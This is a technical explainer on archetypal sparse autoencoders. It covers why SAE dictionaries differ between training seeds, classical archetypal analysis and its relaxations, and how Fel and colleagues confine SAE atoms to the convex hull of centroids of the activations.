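# Archetypal sparse autoencoders: dictionaries confined to the convex hull of the data

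## Sparse autoencoders and why two training runs disagree

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split a neural network's internal signals into pieces that a person can inspect and label. However, two SAEs trained on the same data can end up with quite different pieces even if only their random starting values differ. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant in *Archetypal SAE* to address this problem. An archetypal SAE restricts each piece to a weighted average of data points, with an option to deviate slightly.

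### Codes, atoms and reconstruction

When a network processes a text or an image, each layer produces an activation for every token (a word or part of a word) or image patch. An activation is a vector of d numbers; in the small language model Pythia-160M, d is 768. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) sets out the reasoning that led to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Networks often seem to encode concepts as directions in the space of activations, only a few concepts are present at a time, and there appear to be more concepts than neurons. If so, we should be able to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

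An SAE learns such a list, called a dictionary. Its decoder matrix D has k rows, and each row is an atom, one direction in activation space. Usually k is several times d. The encoder, typically a single linear layer with a bias and a non-linear step, turns an activation into a code of k non-negative weights, most of them zero. The reconstruction is the sum of the atoms, each multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Most SAEs also hold every atom at length one, since otherwise training could lengthen the atoms and shrink the codes without changing the reconstruction.

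Suppose an SAE with d = 2 has three atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activation (2.3, 1.5), the encoder produces the weights 1, 0.3 and 2, and the SAE keeps the two largest. The reconstruction is 1·(1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the SAE keeps only the largest weight, the reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6) and the squared error rises to 1.22.

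R² is the usual measure of reconstruction quality over a whole data set. It is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction explains, calculated as one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. A perfect reconstruction has an R² of 1, and always guessing the mean gives an R² of 0.

A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number K of the largest weights, as in the example. A JumpReLU SAE instead keeps every weight above a threshold, which is learned separately for each atom. The older L1 method adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights, which pushes small weights to zero. Many papers call this kind of SAE "standard" or "vanilla".

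The small example shows how two training runs can disagree. The point (2.2, 1.6) equals 1·(1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8), but it also equals 2.2·(1, 0) + 1.6·(0, 1). Both decompositions use two atoms and leave no error, so a TopK reconstruction loss is the same for either at this one point. More data narrows the choice, but how much is an empirical question.

### One problem under different constraints

SAEs belong to an older family of methods that approximate one matrix by the product of two others. The rows of the matrix A are n activations, and the rows of the matrix Z are their codes. The task is to find the Z and D that minimise ‖A − ZD‖², the sum of the squared differences over all entries. Fel and colleagues compare SAEs with three classical methods that solve the same problem under different constraints.

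| Method | Constraint on the codes Z | Constraint on the atoms D |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | one entry equal to 1, the rest 0 | none; each atom settles at the average of its cluster |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | none | perpendicular to one another, length one |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | no negative entries | no negative entries |
| SAE | output of an encoder; few non-zero entries, none negative | none on direction |

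A standard SAE's decoder is unconstrained, so its atoms can point in any direction, which helps reconstruction. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, Fel and colleagues measured an R² of 0.895 for a TopK SAE with 2,000 atoms, against 0.674 for semi-NMF, a form of NMF that accepts data with negative values. SAEs also train in batches with standard deep learning methods, so they scale to hundreds of millions of activations. However, the older methods gave more repeatable dictionaries.

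The region to which atoms are restricted can be described using shapes such as the convex hull and the cone. If a rubber band is stretched around three pins on a sheet of graph paper at (4, 1), (1, 4) and (3, 3), the band and everything inside it form the convex hull of the three points. The hull is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The point (2.5, 2.5) lies in the hull, halfway between the first two pins. Rays from the origin through every point of the hull fill an endless wedge called the cone, which is the set of all non-negative combinations of the three points, with no condition on the sum of the weights. The point (8, 8) is in the cone because it equals 1.6 times the first point plus 1.6 times the second, but it is far outside the hull.

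The simplex is a set of weights, while the hull and the cone are sets of points. With three pins, each choice of weights is a point in three-dimensional space, and the permitted choices form a flat triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each corner puts all the weight on one pin, and the centre weights the three pins equally. Combining the pins using every choice of weights in the simplex gives the whole hull. SAE codes have no negative entries and need not sum to one, so the reconstructions of any SAE without a bias term lie in the cone of its atoms.

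### Scoring the agreement between two dictionaries

Atoms have no natural order, so atom 5 in one run may correspond to atom 3,012 in another, and researchers must pair the atoms before comparing two dictionaries. They measure how alike two atoms are by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Each atom in one dictionary gets exactly one partner in the other, and researchers choose the pairing with the largest total similarity. The average similarity over its pairs is the matched cosine score. Three atoms have only six possible pairings, which can be checked by hand. For tens of thousands of atoms, researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without checking them all.

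Suppose one run learns atoms P1, P2 and P3 at angles of 0°, 40° and 120° on the sheet of paper, and another learns Q1, Q2 and Q3 at 30°, 70° and 120°. The cosines are:

| | Q1 (30°) | Q2 (70°) | Q3 (120°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (0°) | 0.866 | 0.342 | −0.500 |
| P2 (40°) | 0.985 | 0.866 | 0.174 |
| P3 (120°) | 0.000 | 0.643 | 1.000 |

If we match the closest pairs first, P3 is paired with Q3 and P2 with Q1, which leaves P1 with Q2 and gives an average cosine of 0.776. The best pairing matches P1 to Q1, P2 to Q2 and P3 to Q3. It loses the near-perfect match between P2 and Q1 but has a higher matched cosine score, (0.866 + 0.866 + 1.000) / 3 = 0.911. A looser measure matches each atom in the first run to its nearest neighbour in the second, even if two atoms share the same neighbour. Here that gives 0.950, with Q1 used twice and Q2 unused.

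Because the score is an average, 0.5 could mean that half the atoms recur exactly while the other half have perpendicular partners, or that every atom has a partner 60° away. Fel and colleagues found scores of around 0.5 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2. As a first approximation, they adopted the first interpretation, but the score alone does not establish it.

### How much standard SAEs differ between runs

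The fullest evidence on language models comes from Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. Under their strict test, an atom counts as shared only if it has the same partner in the best pairing of the encoders and the best pairing of the decoders, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

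By that test, two runs shared 42% of their atoms. The cosines fell into two groups, one high and one low, so for these SAEs it is roughly right to picture half the atoms as matching closely and the other half as barely matching. The unmatched share fell slowly as runs were added. With nine runs, about 35% of the atoms in one run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In an SAE with 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, the shared portion was 30%. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and higher K, and rose with longer training.

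Some of the unmatched atoms were interpretable. In one run, Paulo and Belrose found an atom that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A short description of this atom scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it would fire. Its assigned partner in the other run, at a cosine similarity of about 0.10, responded to stray characters inside longer words. On average, though, atoms that recurred in more runs were easier to describe.

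Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. Their measure is the matched cosine score with one change, the absolute value of each cosine, so that an atom and its exact opposite count as a match. (With non-negative codes those two atoms do different jobs, so the change is a generous one.) They trained several kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens and, for each kind, reported the settings with the highest agreement:

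| Type of SAE | Pythia-160M, 16,384 atoms | Gemma-2-2B, 65,536 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| Standard (L1) | 0.474 | 0.572 |

The two results use different measures, an average cosine of 0.8 and a shared fraction of 42%, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. In the TopK runs on Pythia-160M, about 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. These dictionaries were half the size of those that Paulo and Belrose trained on the same model, were trained on activations from a different part of it, and used settings chosen for agreement. Agreement was also higher for atoms that fired more often, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest atoms and 0.96 for the most frequent. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of written descriptions of paired atoms from 1 to 10. The pairs with the highest cosines averaged 8.3 and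 those with the lowest averaged 1.7, which suggests that the cosine tracks meaning.

The two papers disagree about which SAEs are more consistent between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with the L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues found TopK the most consistent and L1 the least, and they cite the 30% overlap as a result for standard SAEs, although the Llama SAEs behind it were TopK. Paulo and Belrose offered a partial explanation in the public discussion of their paper, which Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point to in *Ablating Archetypes*. The runs may have contained different numbers of dead atoms, which almost never fire. A dead atom receives little training, so there is no reason to expect it to match an atom in another run, and it lowers the average overlap. This fits Song and colleagues' results, since their L1 dictionaries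 on Pythia-160M had many more rarely used atoms than their TopK ones. Nobody has yet settled the question with a direct comparison, so any ranking of SAE types by consistency should be reported with the settings used.

In their preprint, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute the disagreement between runs to the non-convex loss, which has many local optima, and the starting point influences which one a run reaches. Song and colleagues add that the disagreement also depends on the number of atoms, which they tested on artificial data with known true directions. When a TopK SAE had exactly as many atoms as there were directions, it recovered them with a score of 0.97. With 160 atoms for 80 directions, the dictionaries scored 0.95 against the true directions but only 0.77 against each other, because several atoms could represent one direction equally well. Part of that gap arises because the comparison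 with the true directions counts only the best 80 atoms. With 80 atoms for 800 directions, agreement between runs fell to 0.60. For a real network, the number of true directions is unknown, and there may be no such number.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee agreement either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference in reconstruction but strictly matched only 2% of its atoms, compared with 29% for an SAE trained on 50 million tokens.

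### Why the disagreement matters

Changing an SAE's seed does not change the network under study, so it is hard to treat an atom that appears under only some seeds as one of the network's own concepts. A researcher who looked for the Supreme Court atom in a run that lacked it could conclude that the network had no such concept. Labels from one run do not carry over to the next, and a safety check that relies on a complete list of concepts can fail if the list is incomplete. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful but not necessarily exhaustive division of activation space. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of the field, likewise advises researchers to report stability across seeds and to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition.

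The disagreement between runs may be less serious than it appears. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the unstable atoms contributed little to reconstruction and lay in small subspaces that did recur between runs. Two runs might therefore recover the same subspace and differ only in the directions used to describe it. That would partly reassure a user who cares about the subspace as a whole, but would help very little if the user has assigned a meaning to a single direction.

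Agreement between runs would not prove that the atoms are real, either. Dorrell shows that the training objective by itself can split a broad concept, such as base64 text, into narrower ones for digits and letters. Two runs with the same objective can both make this split and match perfectly.

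## Archetypal analysis in classical statistics

The constraint in an archetypal SAE comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method about thirty years older. Cutler and Breiman (1994), in *Archetypal Analysis*, developed it for a problem in air-pollution research. The US Environmental Protection Agency had funded computer models of ozone formation that could take 24 hours to simulate one day. A typical project could simulate only a few days, so the researchers needed to choose days that could represent all the others.

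PCA can produce patterns that no real person could have. When it was applied to six head measurements from 200 Swiss soldiers, which the army wanted for designing face masks, some patterns had a negative distance between two points on the head. Cutler and Breiman instead looked for patterns that are mixtures of real individuals, yet extreme enough that every individual is roughly a mixture of the patterns. They called these patterns archetypes.

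### The optimization problem

As before, let the rows of A be n data points in d dimensions. The rows of D are now k archetypes. Archetypal analysis imposes two conditions:

- Each archetype is a weighted average of data points, so D = WA for a k × n matrix W.
- The approximation of each data point is a weighted average of archetypes, so A ≈ ZD for an n × k matrix Z.

The matrices W and Z have non-negative entries, and each of their rows sums to one. The method looks for the W and Z that minimise ‖A − ZWA‖², the squared error summed over all data points.

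For a given set of archetypes, the best approximation of a data point is the nearest point in the archetypes' convex hull, so a data point inside that hull has no error. Archetypal analysis therefore places k archetypes within the convex hull of the data so that their own hull comes as close as possible to the whole data set. The cluster averages in k-means sit in the middle of the points they represent, whereas archetypes can lie at the edges of the data because mixtures of them can represent the points in the middle. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) describes cluster centres as typical representatives and archetypes as extreme ones.

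The weights in Z also tend to be sparse. If a data point lies outside the archetypes' convex hull, the nearest point in the hull is on a face, and only the archetypes at that face's corners need non-zero weights. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes this sparsity as a link between archetypal analysis and dictionary learning.

### A triangular cloud with one, two and three archetypes

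Take eight points in the plane. Three are the corners of a flat triangle, (0, 0), (12, 0) and (6, 3), and the other five form a row inside it, from (4, 1) to (8, 1) in steps of one. The best archetypes are:

| Number of archetypes | Best positions | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 1) | 88 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) and (11, 0.5) | 10 |
| 3 | (0, 0), (12, 0) and (6, 3) | 0 |

A single archetype must have weight 1 for every data point, so all eight points have the same approximation. The point with the smallest total squared distance to a data set is its mean, which is (6, 1) here. The mean is an equally weighted average of the data, so the best single archetype is the same with or without the constraint.

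Two archetypes span a line segment. The base of the triangle is the longest segment available, and its error is 14, with nine from the top corner and one from each of the five inner points. If we raise the segment to a height h, it gets closer to those six points, but its ends must move inward along the sloping sides, away from the two lower corners. The error is then 16h² − 16h + 14, which is lowest at h = 0.5. One archetype is then (1, 0.5), which is five sixths of (0, 0) plus one sixth of (6, 3) and is not itself a data point.

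Three archetypes, one at each corner of the triangle, can reproduce every point in it. For example, the point (4, 1) is 1/2 of (0, 0) plus 1/6 of (12, 0) plus 1/3 of (6, 3).

Cutler and Breiman proved that when the number of archetypes, k, is at least two but smaller than the number of data points on the boundary of the data's convex hull, some best solution has every archetype on that boundary. If an archetype lies strictly inside the hull, it can be moved directly away from another archetype until it reaches the boundary. The new hull of the archetypes contains the old one, so no data point is further from it than before. If k equals the number of boundary points, using those points as the archetypes gives an error of zero.

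The proof does not rule out equally good solutions with an archetype in the interior of the convex hull. In *Consistency of archetypal analysis*, Osting, Wang and colleagues (2020) construct a data set in which some of the best triangles have a corner in the interior, so the common statement that archetypes always lie on the boundary is slightly too strong.

Solutions for different values of k are also not nested. In PCA, adding a third component leaves the first two unchanged. In the small cloud, all the existing archetypes change when k goes from one to two and again from two to three, because each added archetype changes the best positions for the others. An interpretation of two archetypes therefore has to be redone when a third is added.

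### The alternating algorithm

If Z is fixed, the error is a convex function of W, so any local minimum is also a global one. The same is true of Z if W is fixed. It is not true of the two together, because they multiply each other. Cutler and Breiman therefore alternate between them:

1. Choose k different data points at random as the starting archetypes.
2. Hold the archetypes fixed and find the weights of each data point. These are n separate least-squares problems, and each amounts to finding the nearest point in the archetypes' hull.
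3. Hold Z fixed and update the archetypes one at a time. For archetype j, subtract the contributions of the other archetypes from each data point i and divide the remainder by the weight zᵢⱼ. The result is the position at which archetype j would reproduce that data point exactly. Average these positions, weighting each by zᵢⱼ², and move the archetype to the point in the data's hull that is nearest to the average.
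4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error falls by less than a small tolerance.

Suppose we look for two archetypes in the small cloud and start from (0, 0) and (12, 0), with an error of 14. In step 2, the top corner gets a weight of one half for each archetype, and the other points get weights according to their horizontal position. In step 3, the average for the first archetype is (0, 1.56). This is outside the triangle, so the archetype moves to the nearest point in it, (0.62, 0.31). The second archetype then moves to (11.17, 0.42). With new weights, the error falls to 10.3, close to the minimum of 10.

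An archetype can also end up inside the hull of the others, where it may receive no weight from any data point, much like a dead atom in an SAE. Cutler and Breiman suggest replacing it with the data point that has the largest error.

### Archetypal days in Los Angeles

Cutler and Breiman tried the method on a small version of the original problem, using 330 days of measurements from the Los Angeles Basin in 1976. They scaled the nine variables, which included ozone, temperature, humidity and wind speed, to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They focused on the solution with three archetypes.

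One archetype clearly resembled a hot summer day, with ozone in the 92nd percentile, high temperatures and poor visibility. Another looked like a cooler day towards winter, and the third was less clear. The actual summer days clustered near the hot archetype, although the method had no information about the season.

Cutler and Breiman tested how much of the data the three weights preserved by predicting each variable from them with a polynomial regression. R² was 0.85 for ozone and 0.93 for the temperature at the base of the inversion layer, but only 0.45 for wind speed and 0.37 for visibility. Three archetypal days were enough to predict most of the variables well, including ozone, which had prompted the work.

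### Uniqueness and local minima

Many matrix factorizations have a rotational ambiguity. For any invertible k × k matrix Q, the product ZD equals (ZQ⁻¹)(QD), so the atoms QD with the codes ZQ⁻¹ fit the data as well as the originals. Mørup and Hansen (2010), in *Archetypal Analysis for Machine Learning*, showed that archetypal analysis avoids this ambiguity if each archetype draws on at least one data point that no other archetype uses. Alcacer and colleagues state the theorem with the further condition that, for each archetype, some data point is represented by that archetype alone.

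The proof needs both conditions. The new weights, QW and ZQ⁻¹, cannot be negative. If a data point contributes only to archetype j, its column in QW is a positive multiple of column j of Q, so column j of Q has no negative entries. If a data point is represented by archetype j alone, its row in ZQ⁻¹ is row j of Q⁻¹, so that row has no negative entries either. When this holds for every archetype, Q and its inverse are both non-negative, which means Q can only reorder and rescale the archetypes. Rescaling is ruled out because the weights must sum to one, so only the order of the archetypes can change.

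This result excludes only alternatives that Q can produce from the same fit, so two quite different solutions can still have the same error. For example, Osting and colleagues prove that for data spread evenly over a disc, the best k archetypes are the corners of a regular polygon inscribed in the disc. By symmetry, every rotation of that polygon is equally good.

The weights can be ambiguous too. With more than d + 1 archetypes, a data point inside their hull may have several exact sets of weights. For example, if the archetypes are the four corners of a square, the centre is the average of either pair of opposite corners. Classical applications rarely use that many archetypes, but SAEs usually have more than d + 1 atoms, so results for a few archetypes may not hold for SAEs.

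Even if the best solution is unique, the algorithm may miss it. Cutler and Breiman ran 500 random starts on each of three data sets and recorded how often a run ended in a local minimum:

| Data set | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' heads (200 points) | 0% | 27% | 51% | 73% |
| Air pollution (330 points) | 0% | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Plasma temperature curves from a fusion reactor (40 points) | 0% | 37% | 73% | 76% |

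Confining archetypes to the convex hull of the data therefore does not ensure that separate runs reach the same solution, even on tiny data sets. On problems of this size, the remedy is to run the algorithm repeatedly and keep the solution with the lowest error. In these tests, the best solution appeared within the first five runs.

Better starting points are another remedy. Cutler and Breiman warned against choosing initial archetypes that are close together, which can slow the algorithm or lead it to a local minimum. Mørup and Hansen's FurthestSum procedure picks one data point at random, then repeatedly adds the point with the largest total distance from those already chosen. Finally, it discards the first point and picks a replacement by the same rule. The resulting starting points are spread out at the edge of the data, but Mørup and Hansen caution that the algorithm may still not find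 the best solution.

### More data and outliers

A method is statistically consistent if its answer converges as the sample grows. Osting and colleagues proved this for archetypal analysis when the data are independent draws from a distribution with bounded support, meaning that all points fall within some bounded region. If the whole distribution has a single best set of archetypes, the archetypes fitted to the samples converge to it. If it has several, the error still converges, but the fitted archetypes may keep switching between them. The theorem applies to the true minimum for each sample, which the alternating algorithm may not find.

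Convergence can also be very slow in high dimensions. For a distribution that fills a convex region, the bound on the excess error shrinks in proportion to (log n / n)^(1/d). In two dimensions, this factor is about 0.03 for 10,000 points. In 768 dimensions, the size of a Pythia-160M activation, it is still 0.98 for 100 million points, so the general theorem guarantees little at that scale. Real activations may well lie near a subspace of much lower dimension, in which case convergence could be faster.

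For a distribution with unbounded support, such as the normal distribution, the archetypes do not converge as the sample grows, because each new extreme point can enlarge the hull and move them further outward. Osting and colleagues restore consistency by adding a penalty on the spread of the archetypes. The penalty has to be small, because a large one pulls all the archetypes towards the mean.

Outliers cause the same difficulty in a finite sample. If we add a faulty measurement at (6, 30) to the small cloud and fit three archetypes, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (12, 0) and (6, 30) contains all nine points, so its error is zero. The former archetype at (6, 3) is now a mixture of the corners, with only a tenth of its weight on the faulty point. Cutler and Breiman acknowledged this sensitivity, and Eugster and Leisch (2010), in *Weighted and Robust Archetypal Analysis*, confirmed that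 one outlier can break down the solution. They adapted the algorithm to give some points less influence than others.

### Separability

If the data are mixtures of a few true components, archetypal analysis can recover those components exactly only if they lie in the convex hull of the data. Since every data point is a mixture of the components, each component must appear on its own in at least one data point. Donoho and Stodden introduced this condition, called separability, for NMF in 2003. In NMF, the weights need not sum to one, so the data only need to lie in the cone of these single-component points.

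Damle and Sun (2014), in *A geometric approach to archetypal analysis and non-negative matrix factorization*, give two applications where the assumption is common. In satellite images that record many wavelengths, it means every material on the ground fills at least one pixel by itself. In collections of documents, it means every topic has an "anchor word" that appears only in documents on that topic.

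Separability makes the components identifiable, because they are the corners of the data's convex hull. Finding an NMF is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works in every case, but finding these corners is easy. Damle and Sun pick random directions and keep the two data points at the extremes of each. These points are corners, because a linear function on a convex hull reaches its maximum and minimum at corners. The number of directions needed depends on the number and shape of the corners, not on the number of data points. If there are 100 equally prominent corners, which is the best case, about 460 directions are enough to find them all with 99% probability, but a corner that barely sticks out takes many more.

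Without separability, a perfect fit can be misleading. If we delete the three corners from the small cloud, the remaining five points are still mixtures of the same three components, but their hull is only the segment from (4, 1) to (8, 1). Archetypal analysis with k = 2 returns the two ends of that segment with zero error, and no solution inside the hull could recover any of the three components.

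### Letting archetypes leave the hull

This limitation led several researchers to relax the constraint long before anyone applied it to SAEs. Mørup and Hansen did so in their journal article, *Archetypal analysis for machine learning and data mining* (2012). As Alcacer and colleagues describe it, the weights that form an archetype may sum to anything between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, for a small δ. An archetype can then be any point in the hull multiplied by a factor in that range.

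The effect depends on where the origin is. With δ = 0.1, the archetype at (6, 3) in the small cloud could move out to (6.6, 3.3), but the one at (0, 0) could not leave the hull. Ordinary archetypal analysis does not depend on the origin, since shifting the whole cloud shifts the archetypes with it and leaves the weights unchanged.

Javadi and Montanari (2017), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis*, replace the constraint with a penalty. They minimise the total squared distance of the data from the archetypes' hull, plus λ times the total squared distance of the archetypes from the data's hull. As λ grows without limit, this becomes Cutler and Breiman's method. As λ shrinks towards zero, it selects, from the sets of archetypes that fit best, the one closest to the data.

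They demonstrated the difference on 500 points in the plane, generated from three known components, none of which appeared on its own in the data. Cutler and Breiman's algorithm improved only slightly on its starting points because the archetypes could not leave the hull. With λ = 0.0166, the archetypes moved outside the hull and came much closer to the true components.

Javadi and Montanari also proved a robustness result for a close variant of the method, in which every data point must lie within a set distance of the archetypes' hull. If the noise is small enough and the true components are closer to the data, by a clear margin, than any others that could explain it, the error in the estimated components is at most a multiple of the squared noise. The multiple grows with the fifth power of the number of components, so the guarantee is useful mainly when there are few of them.

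A third approach, near-convex archetypal analysis, limits how far each archetype can be from the hull. Of the three, it is the closest to the relaxation in archetypal SAEs.

### Convex NMF

In Ding, Li and Jordan's convex NMF, each atom is still a weighted average of data points, but the codes only have to be non-negative. The reconstructions can therefore lie anywhere in the cone of the atoms, as in an SAE.

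Two atoms are now enough to fit the small cloud perfectly. The cone of (12, 0) and (6, 3) contains the entire triangle, and the corner at the origin has a code of zero. The atom (6, 0) would work as well as (12, 0), with codes twice as large. The data determine each atom's direction but not always its length, so the atoms no longer have to be extreme points.

The position of the origin also matters. If we move the whole cloud up by one unit, the best two atoms become the two lower corners, now at (0, 1) and (12, 1), and the top corner is no longer needed. Archetypal SAEs also confine the atoms and use non-negative codes whose sum is unconstrained, but they compute the codes with a trained encoder.

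## How the constraint is built into a sparse autoencoder

An archetypal SAE differs from an ordinary one only in its decoder. An ordinary SAE learns the k × d entries of the dictionary D directly, whereas an archetypal SAE learns a matrix of mixing weights and calculates D from them. Because the encoder and sparsity rule stay the same, Fel and colleagues could add the constraint to a TopK SAE without other changes, and they note that it also works with JumpReLU. They wanted the constraint for repeatability, and also because an unconstrained atom can point in a direction unrelated to any real activation. A researcher who probes the network along that direction may not activate any meaningful mechanism.

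### Atoms as averages of activations

As in archetypal analysis, each atom is a weighted average of the data points, which here are the activations a₁, …, aₙ in the rows of A:

dᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + … + wᵢₙaₙ

Putting the weights of all k atoms into a k × n matrix W gives the dictionary of an archetypal SAE (A-SAE):

D = WA, where W has no negative entries and each of its rows sums to one.

Every atom then lies in the convex hull of the activations, whatever weights training produces. The reconstruction ZD equals (ZW)A, and ZW has no negative entries because neither Z nor W has any. Reconstructions therefore lie in the cone generated by the data, but they can be far outside the convex hull.

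The reconstruction loss is ‖A − ZWA‖², the same quantity that Cutler and Breiman minimised. As in their method, the atoms are averages of data points. But the approximation of a data point need not be an average of atoms, because the codes can have any sum.

### Why the atoms need not be extreme

The missing condition forces archetypes to spread out so that more of the data falls within their hull. An SAE can instead reproduce data outside the hull by using a larger code. In the earlier example, the three pins are at (4, 1), (1, 4) and (3, 3). The atom (3, 3) reproduces the third pin with a code of 1, the atom (2.5, 2.5) reproduces it with a code of 1.2, and any atom between the two works equally well. As in convex NMF, only the atom's direction matters, so there is no reason for training to push it out to the corner.

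This is true of a TopK SAE, which limits the number of non-zero codes but not their size. An L1 penalty would bring back some of the outward pressure, because longer atoms would allow smaller codes and so a lower penalty.

Sparsity also affects which directions are useful. If K is 1, the SAE approximates each activation by a multiple of one atom. The best atom for a group of activations then points through the middle of the group, so it is more like a cluster average than an archetype.

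The atoms of an archetypal SAE therefore need not be archetypes in Cutler and Breiman's sense. Convex NMF is more similar, since it also doesn't constrain the sum of the codes. But it has no built-in limit on the number of non-zero codes, and it finds the codes by optimizing them for a particular data set, whereas an SAE's encoder computes them in one pass, even for new activations. Fel and colleagues point out that a single update of the codes in NMF resembles a linear layer followed by a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A standard encoder is therefore roughly a one-step substitute for the NMF calculation.

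### Replacing the data with centroids

In the formula D = WA, W has one column for every activation. In the DINOv2 experiments, 1.28 million images with 196 patches each gave about 250 million activations, and the default dictionary had 3,840 atoms, five times the width of an activation. W would have had about 960 billion weights, or 3.8 terabytes at four bytes per weight. Calculating WA at each training step would also have required all the activations. Fel and colleagues consider this infeasible for data sets of more than about 100 million tokens.

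A smaller set C has the same convex hull as A if it contains all the hull's corners, because every point in the hull is a weighted average of them. But finding the corners is intractable in hundreds of dimensions, and a large share of the points may be corners anyway. Suppose the activations were independent draws from a standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions. Each would have a length of about 28, while the other 100 million would seldom extend beyond 6 in its direction. Each activation would then usually be the furthest point in its own direction, and therefore a corner, so almost none could be left out. Real activations have more structure than this, but discarding the interior points may still not shrink the dataset much.

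Fel and colleagues instead run k-means on the activations and use the n′ cluster averages, or centroids, as the rows of C. The dictionary becomes D = WC, where W is now a k × n′ matrix. They call this version A-SAE in their experiments. C stays fixed while the SAE trains. Each centroid is an average of activations, and each atom is a weighted average of centroids, so the atoms remain in the convex hull of the data.

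However, the hull of the centroids is usually smaller than the hull of the data. In the small triangular cloud used earlier, a cluster containing only (12, 0) and (8, 1) would have its centroid at (10, 0.5), and the corner at (12, 0) would lie outside the centroids' hull. In *Archetypal SAEs*, a blog post about the method, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that using centroids loses some coverage. Using more centroids makes the clusters smaller and reduces the loss of coverage. Their main experiments used 32,000 centroids, which was enough for a reconstruction error comparable to that of an unconstrained SAE.

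The position of the centroids also depends on how the activations are prepared. Fel and colleagues report standardizing each coordinate, which normally means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Brzozowski and Chung found neither this step nor any other centring in the public notebook and code library. Subtracting the mean moves every centroid relative to the origin and changes its direction, so the published description and the public code can produce different dictionaries from the same activations.

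### Other ways to choose the reference points

Fel and colleagues compared k-means with four alternatives for reducing the DINOv2 activations to a small set C:

- An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly at random thresholds. Points that end up alone after only a few splits count as anomalies.
- The local outlier factor compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with the surroundings of its neighbours, in order to identify atypical points.
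- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around the dense regions of the data and filters out the points beyond it.
- A reduced convex hull keeps the points that form the corners of the hull after a projection onto the first ten principal components.

K-means performed best in A-SAEs without relaxation. This is a little surprising, since corners should work better in theory and k-means averages them with other points. One explanation is that ten components are too few. A corner of the projected hull is also a corner of the full one, but the projection misses any corner that stands out only in the other 758 dimensions.

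K-means may also have benefited from providing a better starting point. The initial atoms of an A-SAE are points taken directly from C, so the comparison tested each set both as an initial dictionary and as a limit on the atoms. An average of many similar activations is probably a better initial atom than an isolated outlier. Fel and colleagues did not include a random sample of activations among the alternatives, so it is hard to tell how much the clustering itself contributes. They also ran the comparison on only one vision model, and the ranking could differ if atoms were allowed to leave the hull.

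### The relaxed version

Since the centroids miss the extreme points, Fel and colleagues also let each atom move a short distance out of the hull. The relaxed archetypal SAE (RA-SAE) adds a trainable k × d matrix of offsets, Λ:

D = WC + Λ, where each row of Λ has length at most δ.

With δ = 0, an RA-SAE is the same as an A-SAE. A larger δ gives the atoms more freedom and generally improves reconstruction. Unlike the penalty that Javadi and Montanari used, δ is a hard limit, and offsets within it are not penalized. Another earlier relaxation, *Sparse NMF with Archetypal Regularization* (2021), also keeps archetypes near the data's hull, but it looks for archetypes with few non-zero coordinates, whereas the atoms of an RA-SAE are usually not sparse even though its codes are.

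The published formula and the code define the limit differently. In the text, Fel and colleagues write ‖Λ‖² ≤ δ, which bounds the squared norm of the matrix. Their code limits the unsquared length of each row, which is one atom's offset, to δ, and Brzozowski and Chung state the constraint as the code does. If the norm in the text is taken over all entries, as is usual, then with 32,000 atoms and δ = 1 the offsets could have a typical length of only about 0.006, while the code allows each a length of 1. The two would still differ if the squared bound applied to each row separately, since δ = 0.01 would then permit an offset of length 0.1. If the experiments used the published code, the reported values of δ are limits on the length of each offset.

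### One training step

The appendix to *Archetypal SAE* contains a short PyTorch implementation of the dictionary. PyTorch is a software library for training neural networks. A training step with this dictionary goes as follows:

1. Replace every negative entry of W with zero, then divide each row by its sum.
2. Measure the length of each row of Λ. Shrink any row longer than δ to length δ, and leave the others alone.
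3. Calculate the dictionary, D = WC + Λ.
4. Encode a batch of activations, multiply the codes by D and measure the reconstruction loss.
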